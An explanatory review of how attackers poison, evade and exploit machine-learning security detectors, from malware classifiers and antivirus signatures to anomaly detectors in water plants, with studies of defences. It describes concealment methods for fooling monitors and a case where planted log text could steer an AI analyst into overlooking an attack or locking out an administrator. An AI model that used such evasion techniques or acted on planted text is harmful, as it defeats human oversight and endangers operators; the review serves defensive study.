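Checking where data comes from would stop an anonymous uploader, but companies use public feeds because they need software they can't find elsewhere. It would not stop a hijacked sensor, which is a legitimate source. Companies can also examine the files themselves. Dolejš and colleagues let a file into the training data only if three models, trained on separate data, agreed about it. This blocked 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of legitimate data. At that rate, a company that received 500,000 legitimate files a day would have to set aside about 78,000 of them. The 95.6% figure also doesn't cover the lightest alterations, which did the most harm.

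Severi and colleagues tested a filter that looks for unusual combinations among the 32 most important features. In the tree-based classifier's training data, it removed all 6,000 files poisoned by the more effective methods, along with about 11,000 harmless ones. It found only 204 of the 6,000 files poisoned by the stealthier method. The filter is still useful because it pushes attackers towards that stealthier method, which left detection at 83%. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) reviews more recent work, including filters based on disagreement among several models.

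Delayed retraining gives defenders time to correct labels or notice a trend. If the website's detector waited a week before learning from each day's traffic, the attack would still work, but it would first fit under the threshold on day 26 instead of day 10. Kravchik and colleagues got a larger gain on artificial signals by running two detectors that examined sequences of different lengths. The attacker needed eight fake sequences to fool one and five to fool the other, but 62 to fool both.

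A trusted reference set of clean data that attackers can't reach works well against broad damage. Ozbek and colleagues kept clean data for setting thresholds. Any engineer who saw a detector's score on such data fall from 88 to 44 would refuse to deploy it. But backdoors and attacks on single programs hardly affect the overall score. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, average F1 never fell by more than 0.15 points. The reference set exposes these attacks only if it contains the trigger or the targeted program, so it protects popular programs better than a small developer's app.

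Defenders can address this weakness by comparing the new detector with an older one. The website's original threshold of 130 would have raised an alarm on day 2. A classifier trained before the data was poisoned would still flag malware that carries the trigger, so defenders could investigate files that the old model blocks and the new one allows. But old models go out of date. If the website's legitimate traffic grew by two requests a second each day, the original threshold would raise false alarms from day 17. Kravchik and colleagues tested neither delays nor older models, so the case for both rests mainly on reasoning like this.

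### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The clearest public cases involve false labels. Krebs on Security (2015) recounts an experiment, first publicised in 2010, in which a German computer magazine made ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that the antivirus company Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, other companies' products had flagged all ten as dangerous.

In 2015, two former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had deliberately tricked rivals' products into disabling harmless files, according to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Kaspersky strongly denied it. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had already told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to cause such errors, the Lincoln Daily News reported. Kaspersky said it was a victim too, and that someone had manipulated it in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru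 and the games service Steam, according to DV Hardware. Security companies have since become less willing to copy each other's verdicts. These attacks may have corrupted signature lists rather than learned models, but they exploited the same trust in other people's labels as the experiments by Lan and colleagues.

In a 2020 incident, McAfee researchers noticed a burst of uploads from one ransomware family to a popular virus-sharing service. PromptRiskDB reports that the samples' code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had generated the variants automatically, and some didn't run. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, names the service as VirusTotal and classifies the case as poisoning, but its entry doesn't establish what the uploader wanted or whether the samples corrupted any product's training.

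Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) describes attempts to skew training data as the most common form of poisoning seen in practice. Damage can also be accidental. Trend Micro's *New Research Reveals How Adversarial Attacks Can Subvert Machine Learning Systems* mentions a virus that infected a standard Windows file, after which some machine-learning detectors raised more false alarms. Trend Micro names no products and gives no figures.

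None of these cases shows that anyone planted a backdoor in a commercial detector. A backdoor would be much harder to discover than a false alarm, because customers complain when a product blocks a file they need, while malware carrying the trigger passes without an alert.

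## False alarms and automatic responses that do the attacker's work

False alarms do little harm when a person checks and dismisses them, but they do more when thousands arrive every day or when software acts on each one before anyone has looked.

Both problems start with the base rate, which is how common attacks are among the events a detector examines. Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and downloads, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else sounds accurate. But it produces about 10 true alarms a day and 1,000 false ones. If $p$ is the share of events that are malicious, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless events that it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

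$$P = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

Because $p$ is so small, $f$ matters far more than $d$. Catching all attacks instead of 99% of them would add one true alarm every ten days.

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Checking 1,010 alarms a day at five minutes each takes 84 hours, which would keep more than ten analysts busy. The company could instead let software block whatever the detector flags. That would stop the attacks quickly but would also block 1,000 harmless events a day. If each block lasted an hour, the company would be wrongly blocking about 42 users or programs at any moment.

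Let $H$ be the harm that an immediate block prevents when the alarm is real, compared with waiting for a person, and $D$ the harm it does when the alarm is false. Blocking without review is worthwhile on average only if

$$PH > (1-P)D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{D} > \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

With 1% of alarms real, $H$ has to be about 100 times $D$. Locking one employee's account for an hour might pass this test if the alternative is ransomware across the company, but isolating a hospital's main server on the same evidence probably would not.

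### When the attacker creates the alarms

The false alarms described so far were accidental. An attacker can also cause them deliberately, in large numbers or against a chosen target, so a low false-alarm rate on ordinary activity does not indicate what an attacker could cause.

Attackers can forge alarms to exhaust the analysts. If the team can check 1,010 alarms a day and the attacker adds 9,000 by sending harmless traffic that imitates attacks, the team can check only a tenth of the total and, if it picks at random, will miss about 90% of the real alarms. Analysts may also turn off the rule that produces most of the alarms, which could be what the attacker wanted. Automatic response removes this limit on how many alarms can be handled, but every forged alarm then triggers a block.

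An attacker who wants to harm a particular user or program needs to trigger only one alarm. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out. Attacks on learned detectors can be more elaborate. Yang and colleagues poisoned training data so that detectors classified chosen harmless programs as malicious. An endpoint agent that acted on such a detector's output would block those programs for every customer who used them.

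An AI analyst that can respond to attacks creates a further risk, because the attacker may influence which action it takes. Planted text that makes a model overlook an attack might also make it detect one that isn't happening. For example, an attacker could forge a log entry to make it look as if an intruder had taken over the chief administrator's account, and the AI analyst might then lock out the person best able to help. Pandey and Bhujang tested only text that played down attacks, so their success rates don't measure how easily text can provoke a response.

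### Turning antivirus software against its host

The best evidence that attackers can force automatic responses comes from ordinary antivirus signatures. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) worked out which bytes a scanner looks for in a piece of malware by altering parts of the file, rescanning it and noting which changes stopped the scanner from recognising it. Copying only those bytes into a harmless file could make the scanner flag that file as malware, even though the bytes did nothing.

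The researchers used 9,969 malware samples to derive signatures from the open-source scanner ClamAV and four commercial products. On average, 38% of the signatures were simple byte patterns. Most of the others were hashes, which are useless for this attack. In an earlier version of the study, *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016) put the patterns into harmless Windows programs such as Calculator and Paint, and 68% of the patterns set off an alarm. The rate was 95% for ClamAV but only 23% for one commercial product, which seemed to check the surrounding code as well.

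An attacker who can already edit files on the victim's computer has little need for this trick. But many programs save text that strangers send them, and the researchers demonstrated three attacks that exploit this.

| Where the attacker put the pattern | What the antivirus software did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| In a username at a failed login, which the server saved in its log | Deleted the log or moved it elsewhere | Evidence of password guessing disappeared, and tools that read the log to stop guessing could fail |
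| In an email, which Thunderbird saved in its inbox file | Deleted or quarantined the whole inbox | The victim lost access to their email |
| In the name of a cookie, which Chrome saved in its cookie database | Blocked access to the database | The victim had to log in to websites again, giving the attacker a chance to interfere |

These attacks work only if the antivirus software quarantines or deletes files automatically, which was the default in several products. A scanner on the mail server might stop the email first, but only 8% of the patterns set off more than one product. An attacker could therefore often choose a pattern that passes the mail server's scanner and triggers a different company's scanner on the victim's computer.

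In a similar case outside the laboratory, in 2014, Microsoft Security Essentials flagged and removed users' copies of the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of all Bitcoin transactions, because it contained the signature of an old virus. Wressnegger and colleagues say it is unclear how the signature got there or whether anyone intended the result.

Later products had the same weakness. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) describe making Microsoft Defender and a Kaspersky endpoint agent delete files on remote servers. Both work for SafeBreach, which sells security testing. A web request could make Defender delete a server's log. Submitting text through a website's registration form could destroy the site's whole database, because the site stored the text there. Microsoft fixed some of these flaws in April 2023 and rated the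 rest as moderate. Kaspersky planned improvements but had not released a patch by that August. Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024) reports that the security tools offered no way to undo the deletions.

Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne that used machine learning resisted this attack. This is an important limit on the evidence, because learned detectors rarely depend on a few bytes. But an automatic response can do harm even when the detection is correct. In 2022, another SafeBreach researcher, Or Yair, exploited the delay between when a product checked a file and when it deleted it, so that the product deleted something else. According to eSecurity Planet, more than half of 11 products were vulnerable, including SentinelOne's. The attacker needed an ordinary user account on the machine, and the affected companies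 worked on fixes before Yair published the method.

Former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company sabotaged its rivals by exploiting malware signatures, Menn (2015) reported for Reuters in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*. According to *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors’ products*, staff reportedly studied how rival products recognised malware, then made fake samples whose signatures matched those of common harmless files. The sources said the activity peaked between 2009 and 2013 and was partly meant to punish smaller companies for copying Kaspersky's software, according to Dark Reading's *Reuters*.

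Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that it had "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors into generating false positives". The chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that both companies had experimented with ways to expose rivals that accepted shared verdicts without checking them. If so, Kaspersky had at least explored the weakness, but this doesn't show that it deliberately damaged anyone's computer.

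### What response products do without approval

Modern response products can do more than delete files. Microsoft says that its automatic attack disruption acts as soon as it detects a human-operated attack on a device. The automatic responses it lists include cutting off the device's communications, disconnecting a user and suspending a compromised account. Microsoft recommends full automation for dealing with threats, and it notes that attack disruption doesn't wait for approval even on the semi-automatic setting.

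Some vendors now give these powers to AI analysts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) relays the vendor's description of a new AI agent designed to contain "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. High confidence would be a weak safeguard if an attacker could forge the evidence that produces it.

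### Speed against error

The case for acting without approval rests on how fast attackers now move. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about tools that use language models to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools, including at federal agencies and critical infrastructure organisations. The tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and on more targets at once.

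According to security companies' figures cited in the FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, and in the fastest quarter of one company's cases data theft took 72 minutes. If a company needs an hour to approve a block, the average intruder will already have spent half an hour on its other machines.

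*Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can respond at the speed of the attack. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the security vendor Orchid Security, says that companies can't counter autonomous attacks simply by hiring more people. Katmor, who has a commercial interest in the matter, wants the government to set standards for automated containment.

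The official guidance is more cautious. CISA asks organisations to choose people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", which speeds up containment without requiring software to act unattended. In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies also issued guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026). The FBI goes further towards automation by asking organisations to decide beforehand which actions software may take when set conditions are met, but it warns that these actions can interrupt legitimate work.

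Opponents of broad autonomy can accept all the figures on speed and still object to it. Faster attacks increase $H$, the harm that an immediate response prevents, but forged alarms reduce $P$, the chance that an alarm is real, and an attacker who chooses the target can increase $D$, the harm from a wrong response. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gave Zurier the example of someone at a small water utility who gets a warning at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Software that disconnected the wrong machine would cause the interruption an attacker wanted within seconds.

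The two sides therefore disagree less about speed than about how easily attackers can forge alarms and how much harm a wrong response does. Nobody has good public figures on how easily attackers can trigger current response products with forged alarms. Both the ease of forgery and the harm will also differ between actions, so a company can reasonably automate some and not others. It can also gain time by slowing intrusions. CISA recommends dividing networks into separate parts and giving each account only the permissions it needs, and neither measure depends on a detector's output.

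### Limiting what one verdict can do

Reversible actions limit the harm from a mistake. Quarantining a suspicious file preserves it, whereas deleting a database may destroy it for good. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, users of its system can release a contained device or account. The FBI recommends starting with narrow, reversible protections and giving each one a review time. It also recommends a test in which an automatic protection takes effect and notifies someone, and a named person then reverses it. But restoring access later doesn't undo the harm done if a hospital system was unavailable in an emergency.

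CISA recommends keeping copies of logs on a separate, protected system. That would preserve the evidence in the password-guessing attack, as long as antivirus software on the second system couldn't delete the copy too.

A company can also limit how many machines one verdict affects. Suppose it has 10,000 computers and its endpoint agents wrongly flag the accounting program as malware. Without a limit, every computer could lose the program within minutes. If one verdict can affect only 20 computers an hour without approval, and someone notices after two hours, 40 computers lose the program. The same limit would be harmful if ransomware reached 500 computers in an hour, because 480 would stay connected to the network until a person stepped in. Reaching the limit should therefore alert someone immediately.

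Another safeguard is to require more evidence before a disruptive action. Suppose the software at the company with 1,000 false alarms a day blocks something only if a second source confirms the alarm. If that source confirms 1% of the false alarms and 95% of the true ones, false blocks fall from 1,000 to 10 a day, while correct blocks fall only from 9.9 to 9.4. This calculation assumes that the two sources' errors are unrelated. An attacker who can forge both sources removes most of the benefit.

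*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) presents an experimental system that learns from past records which events cause which others. It uses this causal model to restrict the order of its actions, so after a first alert it must collect evidence before making a disruptive response. One software agent proposes ways to stop the threat, and a more cautious agent looks for harmless explanations. If they disagree too much, or the evidence-quality score is too low, the system refers the decision to a person.

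On a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. It also caught slightly more attacks than any of them. Removing the causal model raised the false-alarm rate to 59.4%, and removing the cautious agent raised it to 21.2%.

These are large improvements, but most alarms would still be false where attacks are rare. The published figures imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks, which is why 99.7% of the system's alarms were correct. At the company with 10 attacks among a million events, the same error rates would produce about 18,000 false alarms a day and fewer than 10 true ones. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the system is ready for use. They describe an attacker who manipulates records to provoke needless blocking, but give no separate error rates for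 such attacks.

For critical equipment, the FBI advises leaving any action that could interrupt an essential service to the person with authority over that service. That person should write down in advance when they would take the service offline and name a substitute. Some industrial systems are safer running in a restricted mode that admits only known users than shut down completely. Microsoft's product supports part of this approach by letting customers exempt groups of devices and particular accounts from automatic containment. An exempt administrator's account is especially useful to an intruder, so it needs stronger protection of other kinds.

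Requiring approval brings back the flooding problem, because an attacker can generate approval requests as easily as alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping requests that share a cause, limiting how many each analyst receives, and leaving the less risky ones for later. An attacker who learned how the system ranks risk could then try to make the real intrusion rank low, so that analysts would leave its request for later.

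## Hiding an attack from detectors in industrial plants

Detectors in factories, power grids and water plants can monitor the physical process. An intruder who opens a valve changes the flow in a pipe and then the level in a tank, and sensors measure both. To hide the attack, the intruder has to falsify some of these readings so that they still fit the rest.

An industrial control system repeats a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A small industrial computer, called a programmable logic controller, compares the measurement with its instructions and sends a command to an actuator, such as a pump or valve. The level changes, and the sensor measures it again. The controllers also report to a supervisory system, where operators watch the plant and where the detector usually runs.

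Much of the research uses Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down but working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which store raw water, add chemicals, filter the water, remove chlorine, force the water through fine membranes and distribute it. In the first stage, a valve lets water into a tank and a pump moves it on. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a rule the plant should obey: if the level in this tank is 500 mm or less, the valve should be open within 12 seconds. SWaT's public dataset contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven of those days and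 underwent a total of 36 attacks over the other four.

### Raising an alarm from sensor readings

Recordings of attacks on plants are scarce, so engineers usually train these detectors on normal operation only. One kind of detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that takes in all the readings and tries to reproduce them. Another kind predicts the next readings from recent ones. Either way, the network learns how the readings normally relate to each other, and its errors grow when something breaks the pattern. If $r_i$ is the reading from sensor $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the network's version of it, a typical detector raises an alarm when the mean squared error exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

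$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \hat r_i)^2 > \theta.$$

Suppose a plant has ten sensors and a threshold of 0.05. An intruder forces more water into a tank that is already nearly full. The network's training data never included such a high level together with these flows, so its squared error for the level is 1.0. The other nine errors are 0.01 each. The intruder then replaces the inflow and outflow readings with values that normally accompany a high level. The network now predicts a high level, and its error for the level falls to 0.2. The false flows fit the other readings slightly less well, so their errors rise to 0.05.

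| Squared error | Before concealment | After concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Inflow and outflow | 0.01 each | 0.05 each |
| Seven other readings | 0.01 each | 0.01 each |
| Mean | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| Result | Alarm | No alarm |

The water is still pouring into the tank. Only the report of it has changed, and the operators have lost their warning.

Averaging the errors across readings helps an intruder hide a large error in one of them. If every other error is 0.01, one reading out of ten can have an error of up to 0.41 without setting off the alarm. In a plant with 82 readings and the same threshold, that error can reach 3.29. A detector that also checked each reading separately, with a limit of 0.1, would have caught the level in this example.

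### Silencing every alarm

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) attacked a detector of this stricter kind. It predicted SWaT's readings, added up the recent prediction errors for each one, and raised an alarm if any total exceeded the limit for that reading. The simulated attacker knew the detector completely and could predict how the plant would behave, apart from random noise in the sensors. An attack counted as hidden only if it raised no alarm from start to finish.

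The simpler of two methods sends the detector its own prediction in place of the real reading. The error for that sensor is then zero, but sensors outside the attacker's control can still raise an alarm. The second method searches for a sequence of false readings that keeps every total under its limit. This is harder than altering a photograph, because the detector uses each false reading both to check its last prediction and to make its next one. Changing a reading therefore also changes the next prediction, and a change that should have reduced the error sometimes increased it. The researchers needed a search method that tested different step sizes before taking each step.

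They began with the sensor that exceeded its limit most, added others until the alarms stopped, and then dropped any they no longer needed.

| What the detector monitored | Attacks detected before concealment | Attacks then hidden | Average number compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sensors | 24 of 34 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 sensors and actuators | 29 of 34 | 27 | 3.74 |

(The total is 34 because Zizzo and colleagues merged two pairs of attacks that ran back to back.)

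The number of sensors an attacker had to compromise to hide an attack depended on how many sensors raised alarms. With 12 sensors, hiding an attack that raised alarms on fewer than six meant compromising an average of 1.4 sensors, compared with 5.63 for the other attacks. One attack, meant to drain a tank too far, raised alarms on four sensors, and falsifying the readings of a single level sensor stopped all of those alarms.

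For comparison, the researchers tried a replay attack, which sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. It had to falsify an average of 10.26 of the 26 sensors and actuators, and still failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could falsify only the 12 sensors, the replay hid just two attacks.

The optimised attacks were also fragile when the detector changed. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector with the same design and data, only 18 of the 23 hidden attacks also evaded it, and only 15 of the 27 did in the harder case. A plant that retrains its detector could therefore expose some attacks that an intruder had already prepared.

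### Control over part of the plant

A water company's pumping stations may be kilometres apart, and an intruder might control only one. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied this limit on two water distribution systems: BATADAL, a simulated network with 43 readings, and WADI, a physical testbed from which they used 82. Their detector averaged the errors, as in the example above. They set the threshold so that 99.5% of the training data fell below it.

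An attacker who knew the detector found the reading with the largest error, tried other values from that sensor's normal range, kept any improvement and repeated the process. An attacker who didn't know the detector recorded normal traffic and trained an autoencoder on it. During the attack, the autoencoder took about five milliseconds or less to convert abnormal readings into ones that resembled normal operation. The table gives the share of readings taken during attacks that the detector still flagged.

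| Attacker | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Controls all sensors, replays old data | 0% | 7% |
| Controls all sensors, knows the detector | 14% | 7% |
| Controls all sensors, uses own autoencoder | 14% | 31% |
| Controls one controller's sensors, replays old data | 36% | 64% |
| Controls one controller's sensors, knows the detector | 34% | 12% |
| Controls one controller's sensors, uses own autoencoder | 34% | 36% |

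On WADI, falsifying four of the 82 sensors cut detection from 68% to 12%. An attacker who could see and change only the data at one controller did less well, reducing detection to 45% on WADI and 39% on BATADAL. Training the autoencoder took little data. An attacker with 16 hours of recordings from WADI and control of all the sensors cut detection to 24%.

Replaying old data for only some sensors can help or hurt an attacker. In Erba and colleagues' tests on BATADAL, it raised extra alarms for some choices of sensor, but replaying one controller's sensors cut detection from 60% to 36%. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. The paper's explanation is that old data clashes with current data.

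The researchers also ran the detector live on WADI and manipulated the plant in five ways. The detector flagged four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when false sensor readings hid them. This shows that an attacker can calculate false readings fast enough to hide an attack in progress. However, the attacker in this test controlled every sensor, and the researchers simulated the falsification without breaking into the network.

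The percentages in the table also make the attacks look better hidden than they were. In a sample of SWaT's logs that Jia and colleagues print, the water level in the first tank was rising at about 0.18 mm a second. At that rate, it would take 54 minutes to go from 524 mm to the safe limit of 1,100 mm. A detector that checked the readings every second and flagged 12% of them would raise the alarm almost 400 times before then. Flagged readings probably cluster, so some attacks may have passed unnoticed while others set off many alarms. For a slow attack, the stricter test used by Zizzo and colleagues is more informative.

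### Power-system data

Some industrial detectors learn from labelled attacks, as malware classifiers do. In *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested two such detectors, a random forest and a single decision tree, on data from a small model of a power grid with two generators and four circuit breakers. They assumed the attacker was an insider, such as the chief network engineer, who had the data and knew which of its 128 features the detector used, but not which machine-learning model. They used a substitute neural network to create altered attacks, then tried these on both detectors.

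In the worst cases, F1 fell by 6 points for the random forest (from 61 to 55) and by 11 points for the decision tree (from 60 to 49). The preprint of the same title (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reported larger falls of 16 and 20 points. The two versions used different test sets, with attacks making up about 70% of the preprint's examples and less than 30% of the published version's. The preprint's 16-point figure may also be an error, because the scores it reports for the random forest, 67 and 57, are only ten points apart.

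F1 understates the attacker's gain. By the published counts, both detectors caught slightly more than half of the attack examples at first, but in the worst cases the random forest caught 34% and the decision tree 27%. Neither was a good detector to begin with, since both wrongly flagged about 40% of harmless examples. Some alterations made the attacks easier to detect.

The experiment altered rows of data, with no check that a real grid could produce the new values. One alteration moved a voltage angle from 0.76 to the top of its scale while hardly changing the related measurements. The study is therefore good evidence that these two models were fragile, but it only weakly supports the idea that an insider could hide an attack on a grid.

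### Sending true readings late

More recent attacks change the timing of messages but not their contents. For *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a system that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third, using a commercial Siemens controller and ordinary industrial network equipment. The attacker could intercept and delay messages between the controller and the sensors and valves. A late command makes a valve close late, which spoils the mixture and can wear out the equipment.

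Two programs learned the attack by reinforcement learning. One chose when to strike and how long the delay should last, and the other chose which messages to hold back. They received a reward of

$$R = \alpha D + \beta(1 - C),$$

where $D$ is the disturbance to the process and $C$ is how detectable the action was. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.45$, so damage counted slightly more than stealth. A single program that made both decisions learned more slowly and was easier to detect. The programs trained in a simulation, and the researchers then tested them on the physical system.

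Five neural-network detectors caught 84% to 99% of a crude attack that delayed messages at random. The cautious version of the learned attack was much better at evading them.

| What the attacker knew | Share of attack data detected | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | 69–70% | 68–71% |
| Part of the detector's design | 28–37% | 43–50% |
| Everything | 0.1% or less | 5–7% |

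Most of the difference came from the attacker's knowledge of the detector. Even the 70% in the first row may overstate how well the detectors worked, because about half of their alarms were false. If the test data contained equal amounts of normal and attack data, the detectors would also have flagged about 68% of the normal data, making them barely better than guessing.

The cautious attack shifted the process about 3% from its target, and a more aggressive version shifted it 9%. A 3% error could ruin a batch of medicine but might not matter in a tank of washing water. Unlike in the earlier studies, where false readings concealed a large physical effect, the attacker here stays hidden largely by keeping the effect small, so the harm has to build up over time. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to suit mixing, dosing and filtration. In fast machinery and safety systems, a delay of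 a few milliseconds may be obvious.

### What the experiments assume

All of these attackers were already inside the plant's network or had an insider's access. elShehaby and Matrawy argued that, in office networks, an intruder with this much access is no longer a machine-learning problem. Their argument is less convincing for a plant, where detectors exist partly to catch someone who has already got in. An intruder who can open a valve may still need to fool a detector to keep it open for an hour.

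Zizzo and colleagues and Erba and colleagues all assumed that the attacker could send false readings to the detector without also sending them to the controller. If both receive the same data, a false reading also changes what the plant does. For example, a controller that receives a false low level may open the inlet valve even if the attacker wants it closed. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same false data had to both fool the detector and carry out the physical attack. That study found no effective attack, even though the attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states. The way a plant routes its data may therefore matter as much as the choice of detector.

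A real attacker may not know everything about the detector, but this gives a plant only limited protection. The attacker in Erba and colleagues' study needed only recordings of normal operation, because any good detector for a plant has to learn the same physics. Attacks prepared with the autoencoder also worked against two other types of neural network.

Researchers have heavily reused the same small datasets. Most results on SWaT depend on the same 36 hand-designed attacks. Umer and colleagues searched the SWaT data for combinations of valve, pump and flow states that tended to occur together, and generated 117,960 attack patterns, many of them presumably close variants. Of the first 15 patterns they list as tested on the plant, 11 had a harmful effect (such as a tank that kept filling), one had no harmful effect, and three matched what the plant was already doing. A detector that performs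 well on the original 36 attacks may still miss many others.

Reuse also makes the detectors look better than they are. Jia and colleagues chose their alarm limits using labelled attacks, which a real plant wouldn't have. Normal behaviour can also change, and one of SWaT's water-quality sensors drifted outside the range of its training data within the 11 days of recording, without any attack. Zizzo and colleagues therefore left out all the chemical sensors, so their detector could not have noticed tampering with the dosing if the flows and levels looked normal.

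These weaknesses don't all bias the results in the same direction. Some of the attacks may look stronger than they are because poor detectors are easier to fool. But a large plant has more sensors, more noise and more legitimate changes than a testbed, so its engineers may have to set looser limits to avoid false alarms, which could make attacks easier to hide.

### Checking readings against physics

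A plant can also check its readings against rules that engineers write from their knowledge of the process, often called invariants. The simplest is that water doesn't vanish. If a tank has a base area $A$, the change in its level $\Delta h$ over a time $\Delta t$ should satisfy

$$A\,\Delta h = (q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t,$$

where $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. Suppose 3 cubic metres an hour flow into a tank with a base of 2 square metres and nothing flows out. The level should rise 25 mm a minute. An intruder who reports a steady level for ten minutes leaves 250 mm of water unexplained. To satisfy the rule, they must falsify a flow reading as well, and that reading may appear in another rule for the next tank.

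Jia and colleagues tested how well rules work alongside a neural-network detector. On SWaT, they added noise to the sensor readings and changed the reported states of valves and pumps. These changes reduced the network's accuracy from 89.4% to 28.8%, but SWaT's rules caught 88% of the altered data. One rule about two pumps accounted for 71% of what the rules caught.

The researchers then adapted the attack using a genetic algorithm. It generated combinations of valve and pump states, kept those that passed the rules with the smallest changes, and mixed and altered them to produce more. The resulting data passed every rule and still reduced the network's accuracy to 39.6%.

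The drop in accuracy overstates how well the attack was hidden, because accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed attacks, and Jia and colleagues were trying to cause both. After the adapted attack, the network still flagged 76% of the readings that counted as attacks, down from 86%. Most of the lost accuracy came from false alarms, since only 14% of its alarms were now correct. Operators facing that many false alarms might well ignore the real ones, but they would know that something was wrong. The attacker also had to learn whether each attempt passed the rules. In a running plant, a failed attempt could raise an alarm, so the attacker would need a private copy of the rule checker. Jia and colleagues didn't test whether the attack could damage the plant.

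Rules are therefore a useful second check, particularly against attackers who don't know about them, but they don't protect a detector from someone who controls every reading a rule uses. Pasikhani and colleagues left rule-based detectors out of their study, so it doesn't show whether limits on how fast a valve must respond would have exposed their delays.

### Sensors the attacker can't reach

An independent sensor sends its reading to the detector by a separate route, so an intruder in the main network can't change it. In the example with ten sensors, a second water-level sensor of this kind would still report the rising water. The detector could compare that reading directly with the expected level, without averaging the error with nine others.

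None of these studies adds an independent sensor and repeats the attack. The case for adding one is that most attackers did much worse when they controlled fewer readings. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor's signal, so that the detector could recognise a forgery, would eventually prevent this kind of attack on the plant's network but would also hinder normal operation. Many plants have equipment that is decades old and can't support authentication.

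Protecting a few sensors would be cheaper, and a plant could use the attacks to choose which ones. Zizzo and colleagues found that falsifying a single flow or level sensor was sometimes enough to hide an attack. A plant could search for such sensors by attacking its own detector, protect the ones the attacks rely on most, and repeat the search to see how many others an attacker would then need. It would also have to protect the computer running the detector, because an intruder who controlled that computer could falsify the readings there even if they had arrived securely.

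### Training on hidden attacks

Detectors trained only on normal data can't learn from hidden attacks without a change of design. Jia and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier to recognise falsified readings. It was nearly perfect when the noise in the test matched the noise in training. On SWaT, a neural network trained on sensor readings with 10% noise did no better than chance on readings with 1% noise, but a random forest trained on 1% noise recognised every other kind of noise. On WADI, random forests did well whatever noise they were trained on. Training on the subtlest attacks available seems the better choice, but results from one plant may not hold at another.

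Adversarial training also gave Anthi and colleagues mixed results. It improved the random forest against every setting of the attack, but clearly improved the decision tree against only about 30% of them. Pasikhani and colleagues' best defence combined several detectors, adversarial training and a detector trained by reinforcement learning. It caught an average of 52% of attack data across different kinds of attacker, compared with 33% for a plain combination of three detectors.

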